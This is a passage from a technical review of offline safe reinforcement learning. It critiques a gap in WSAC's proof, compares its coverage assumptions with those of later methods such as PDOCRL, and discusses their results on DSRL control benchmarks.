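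The proof of Theorem 5.2 assumes that the reference policy has no penalty, as in Theorem 4.1. The published algorithm violates this assumption because it penalises each action separately for any cost above the reference policy's average.

In a one-step decision, one action has reward 1 and cost 1, and the other has reward 0 and cost 0. The baseline picks each half the time, so its average reward and cost are both 0.5. If the critics' estimates are exact and Λ = 10, the costly action scores 1 − 10 × 0.5 = −4 and the zero-cost action scores 0, so the learner ends up choosing the zero-cost action. Its reward falls from 0.5 to 0, although according to the theorem the loss should vanish with enough data and updates.

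The problem does not arise when the reference policy always takes the same action in a given state, but then the data it collects contain no other actions for that state. Applying the penalty to the policy's average cost, rather than to each action, should repair the proof if the update rule can handle the changed objective. Theorem 4.1 and the neural version of WSAC already apply the penalty this way.

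The cost bound has another gap when the reference policy is not the one that collected the data. The proof must cancel twice the cost critic's mismatch, but the critic's objective cancels only β/Λ times the mismatch. Theorem 5.2 sets β = 2, which is too small when Λ is above 1. Giving the cost critic a separate β of at least 2Λ closes the gap. When the reference is the baseline, the mismatch term does not appear, and the companion Theorem 5.6 allows any β, with errors that grow in proportion to β + 1.

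### Covering one policy instead of all

The method of Le and colleagues needs finite concentrability for every policy under consideration. WSAC needs the data to cover only the reference policy, because the reversed performance difference lemma averages over states that the baseline visited. When the reference is the baseline, coverage is perfect by definition. If the new policy would reach states missing from the data, the critics give those states pessimistic values, which don't need to be accurate.

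The coverage measure is also milder, because it uses the root mean square of the ratios instead of the worst one. In the earlier example of a large dose that clinicians give to 1 per cent of patients in some state, K, the worst ratio, was 100. If both policies spend 1 per cent of their time in that state, the root mean square is only about 1.4.

Wei and colleagues stress that the reference can be any policy the data covers, even the best safe one. But the algorithm has to query the reference policy in every recorded state, so a hospital could use the best safe policy as the reference only if it already had that policy.

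Wei and colleagues also conjecture that methods which tune a penalty weight on cost cannot work when the data covers only a single policy. Such a method adjusts the weight according to the current policy's cost, so it seems to need a reliable cost estimate for every policy it tries. The researchers add that these methods solve a two-player game, and cite a 2022 result by Cui and Du that single-policy coverage is not enough to solve such games from fixed data.

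Later work contradicts the conjecture. *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs* (2024) tunes a Lagrange multiplier using data with only partial coverage, in environments where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025) removed the linearity assumption in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*. Their algorithm, PDOCRL, needs the data to cover one optimal policy.

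PDOCRL avoids the obstacle by using the average cost of reweighted records instead of estimating the current policy's cost. It keeps a weight on each recorded step and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier for the cost constraint according to this average, which the learner can always compute reliably because the weights have an upper limit. A critic penalises disagreement between the weights and the policy, so that by the end the reweighted records describe the policy's own behaviour.

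With probability at least 1 − δ, PDOCRL's policy earns a reward within ε_n of the best possible under the cost limits and exceeds no limit by more than ε_n. This error shrinks with the square root of the number of records and grows in proportion to the concentrability of the optimal policy. The guarantee requires that the user know an upper bound on that concentrability, that some policy stay strictly below every cost limit, and that the critic be able to represent every candidate policy's values.

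This guarantee is for fixed cost limits, but it can also protect the baseline's performance. If a hospital sets the limit at its existing policy's cost, that policy meets the limit, so the best policy within the limit achieves at least as much reward. A policy close to that optimum then satisfies the joint guarantee, up to the error. WSAC still requires less data coverage, because data collected with the baseline always covers the baseline.

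Chemingui and colleagues argue that most measures of coverage hardly depend on the reward, so the same data can be used for every cost penalty. But their method needs data on the policy that is best under each penalty, and this policy changes with the penalty. The data must therefore cover several policies, though far fewer than all of them.

### Results on four control tasks

Wei and colleagues tested a neural version of WSAC on four simulated tasks from the DSRL collection. In two, a ball or a car has to circle quickly without leaving a safe zone. In the other two, a small robot has to press the right button or push a box to a goal while avoiding hazards. The table gives normalised reward, then cost, which has a limit of 1. Plain imitation copies all the recorded behaviour, so it is roughly the baseline.

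| Task | Imitation | Imitation of safe runs only | WSAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 0.70 / 0.95 | 0.61 / 0.49 | 0.75 / 0.27 |
| Car, circle | 0.57 / 1.43 | 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Robot, button | 0.26 / 1.75 | 0.12 / 0.69 | 0.13 / 0.67 |
| Robot, push | 0.13 / 0.67 | 0.20 / 1.35 | 0.07 / 0.52 |
| Average | 0.42 / 1.20 | 0.38 / 0.80 | 0.41 / 0.51 |

WSAC kept the cost within the limit and below that of imitation on all four tasks. On the circle tasks, it also earned more reward than imitation. On the button and push tasks, it earned only about half as much. This is defensible on the button task, where imitation far exceeded the limit. On the push task, imitation was already within the limit, so WSAC gave up reward for a cost reduction that the constraint did not require. The difference there is small in absolute terms, and with three training runs per task it may be partly chance.

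A lower reward than the baseline's is what the theorem is supposed to prevent, but these results do not refute it. At this scale the error terms permit any loss. The neural version also departs from the theory in several ways:

- It returns the last policy instead of the mixture.
- It measures mismatch by squared errors, although Wei and colleagues had chosen weighted averages precisely because squared errors need a stronger assumption.
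- It adds a constant of about 30 to the estimated cost before updating the policy, which makes it more cautious than the theory requires and may explain some of the lost reward.
- It keeps Λ between 1 and 20. With γ = 0.99, the term V_max/Λ is then at least 5, when the average cost cannot exceed 1.

An experiment in a small tabular environment casts doubt on how much the penalty contributes. With all its parts, WSAC had an average cost of 0.014 and a reward of 0.788. Removing the penalty on extra cost changed neither figure. Removing the mismatch term raised the cost to 0.323, more than three times the limit of 0.1, and lowered the reward to 0.684. WSAC's low cost and higher reward therefore depended on keeping the critics consistent with the data, and the experiment left the penalty, which is supposed to keep the cost down, largely untested.

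Ko and colleagues tested PDOCRL on eight DSRL tasks, including the two circle tasks. Its average cost was within the limit on all eight, but its average reward was 0.30, compared with 0.52 for imitating safe runs. On several tasks its reward was close to zero, and it is easy to stay within the limit at such low reward. On one drone task the cost averaged 0.84 with a spread of 1.01, so some results must have exceeded the limit.

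### Guarantees for something other than the policy

No later work appears to give a guarantee for neural networks that covers both reward and cost and is informative with realistic amounts of data. Two recent papers prove different results.

In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) note that existing guarantees for safe policy improvement largely concern fixed datasets and states that can be listed in a table. They prove similar guarantees for neural networks that learn a model of their environment, and show that each update improves the policy if the new policy stays within a specified neighbourhood of the current one. Their algorithm matched or beat strong competitors on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. But it collects new data with every policy, so it does not help an organisation that has only a fixed dataset. The guarantee also covers only a single reward.

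*Certified Safety Curation* (Haroon and Fleming, 2026) works with fixed data and certifies the training set. A network trained on comparisons of short clips ranks the recorded trajectories by apparent safety. People then judge whether each of 200 randomly chosen trajectories is within the cost limit. The method tests the top 15 per cent of the ranking, then progressively larger selections, and stops at the first failure, much like testing mixtures with the baseline in a fixed order. It has at most a 10 per cent chance of certifying a selection in which more than a quarter of the trajectories are unsafe. About 30 of the 200 judged trajectories fall in the top 15 per cent, and that selection passes only if at most four of them are unsafe.

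The final policy imitates the selected trajectories. The method issued a certificate on four of 15 DSRL tasks, and the policies stayed within the cost limit on all four. On the other 11, it issued no certificate and used a cautious selection, and eight of those policies stayed within the limit. However, a certificate for the data does not guarantee that the policy will stay within the limit. Even when every label was known and the policies imitated only trajectories within the limit, they exceeded it on three of the 15 tasks.
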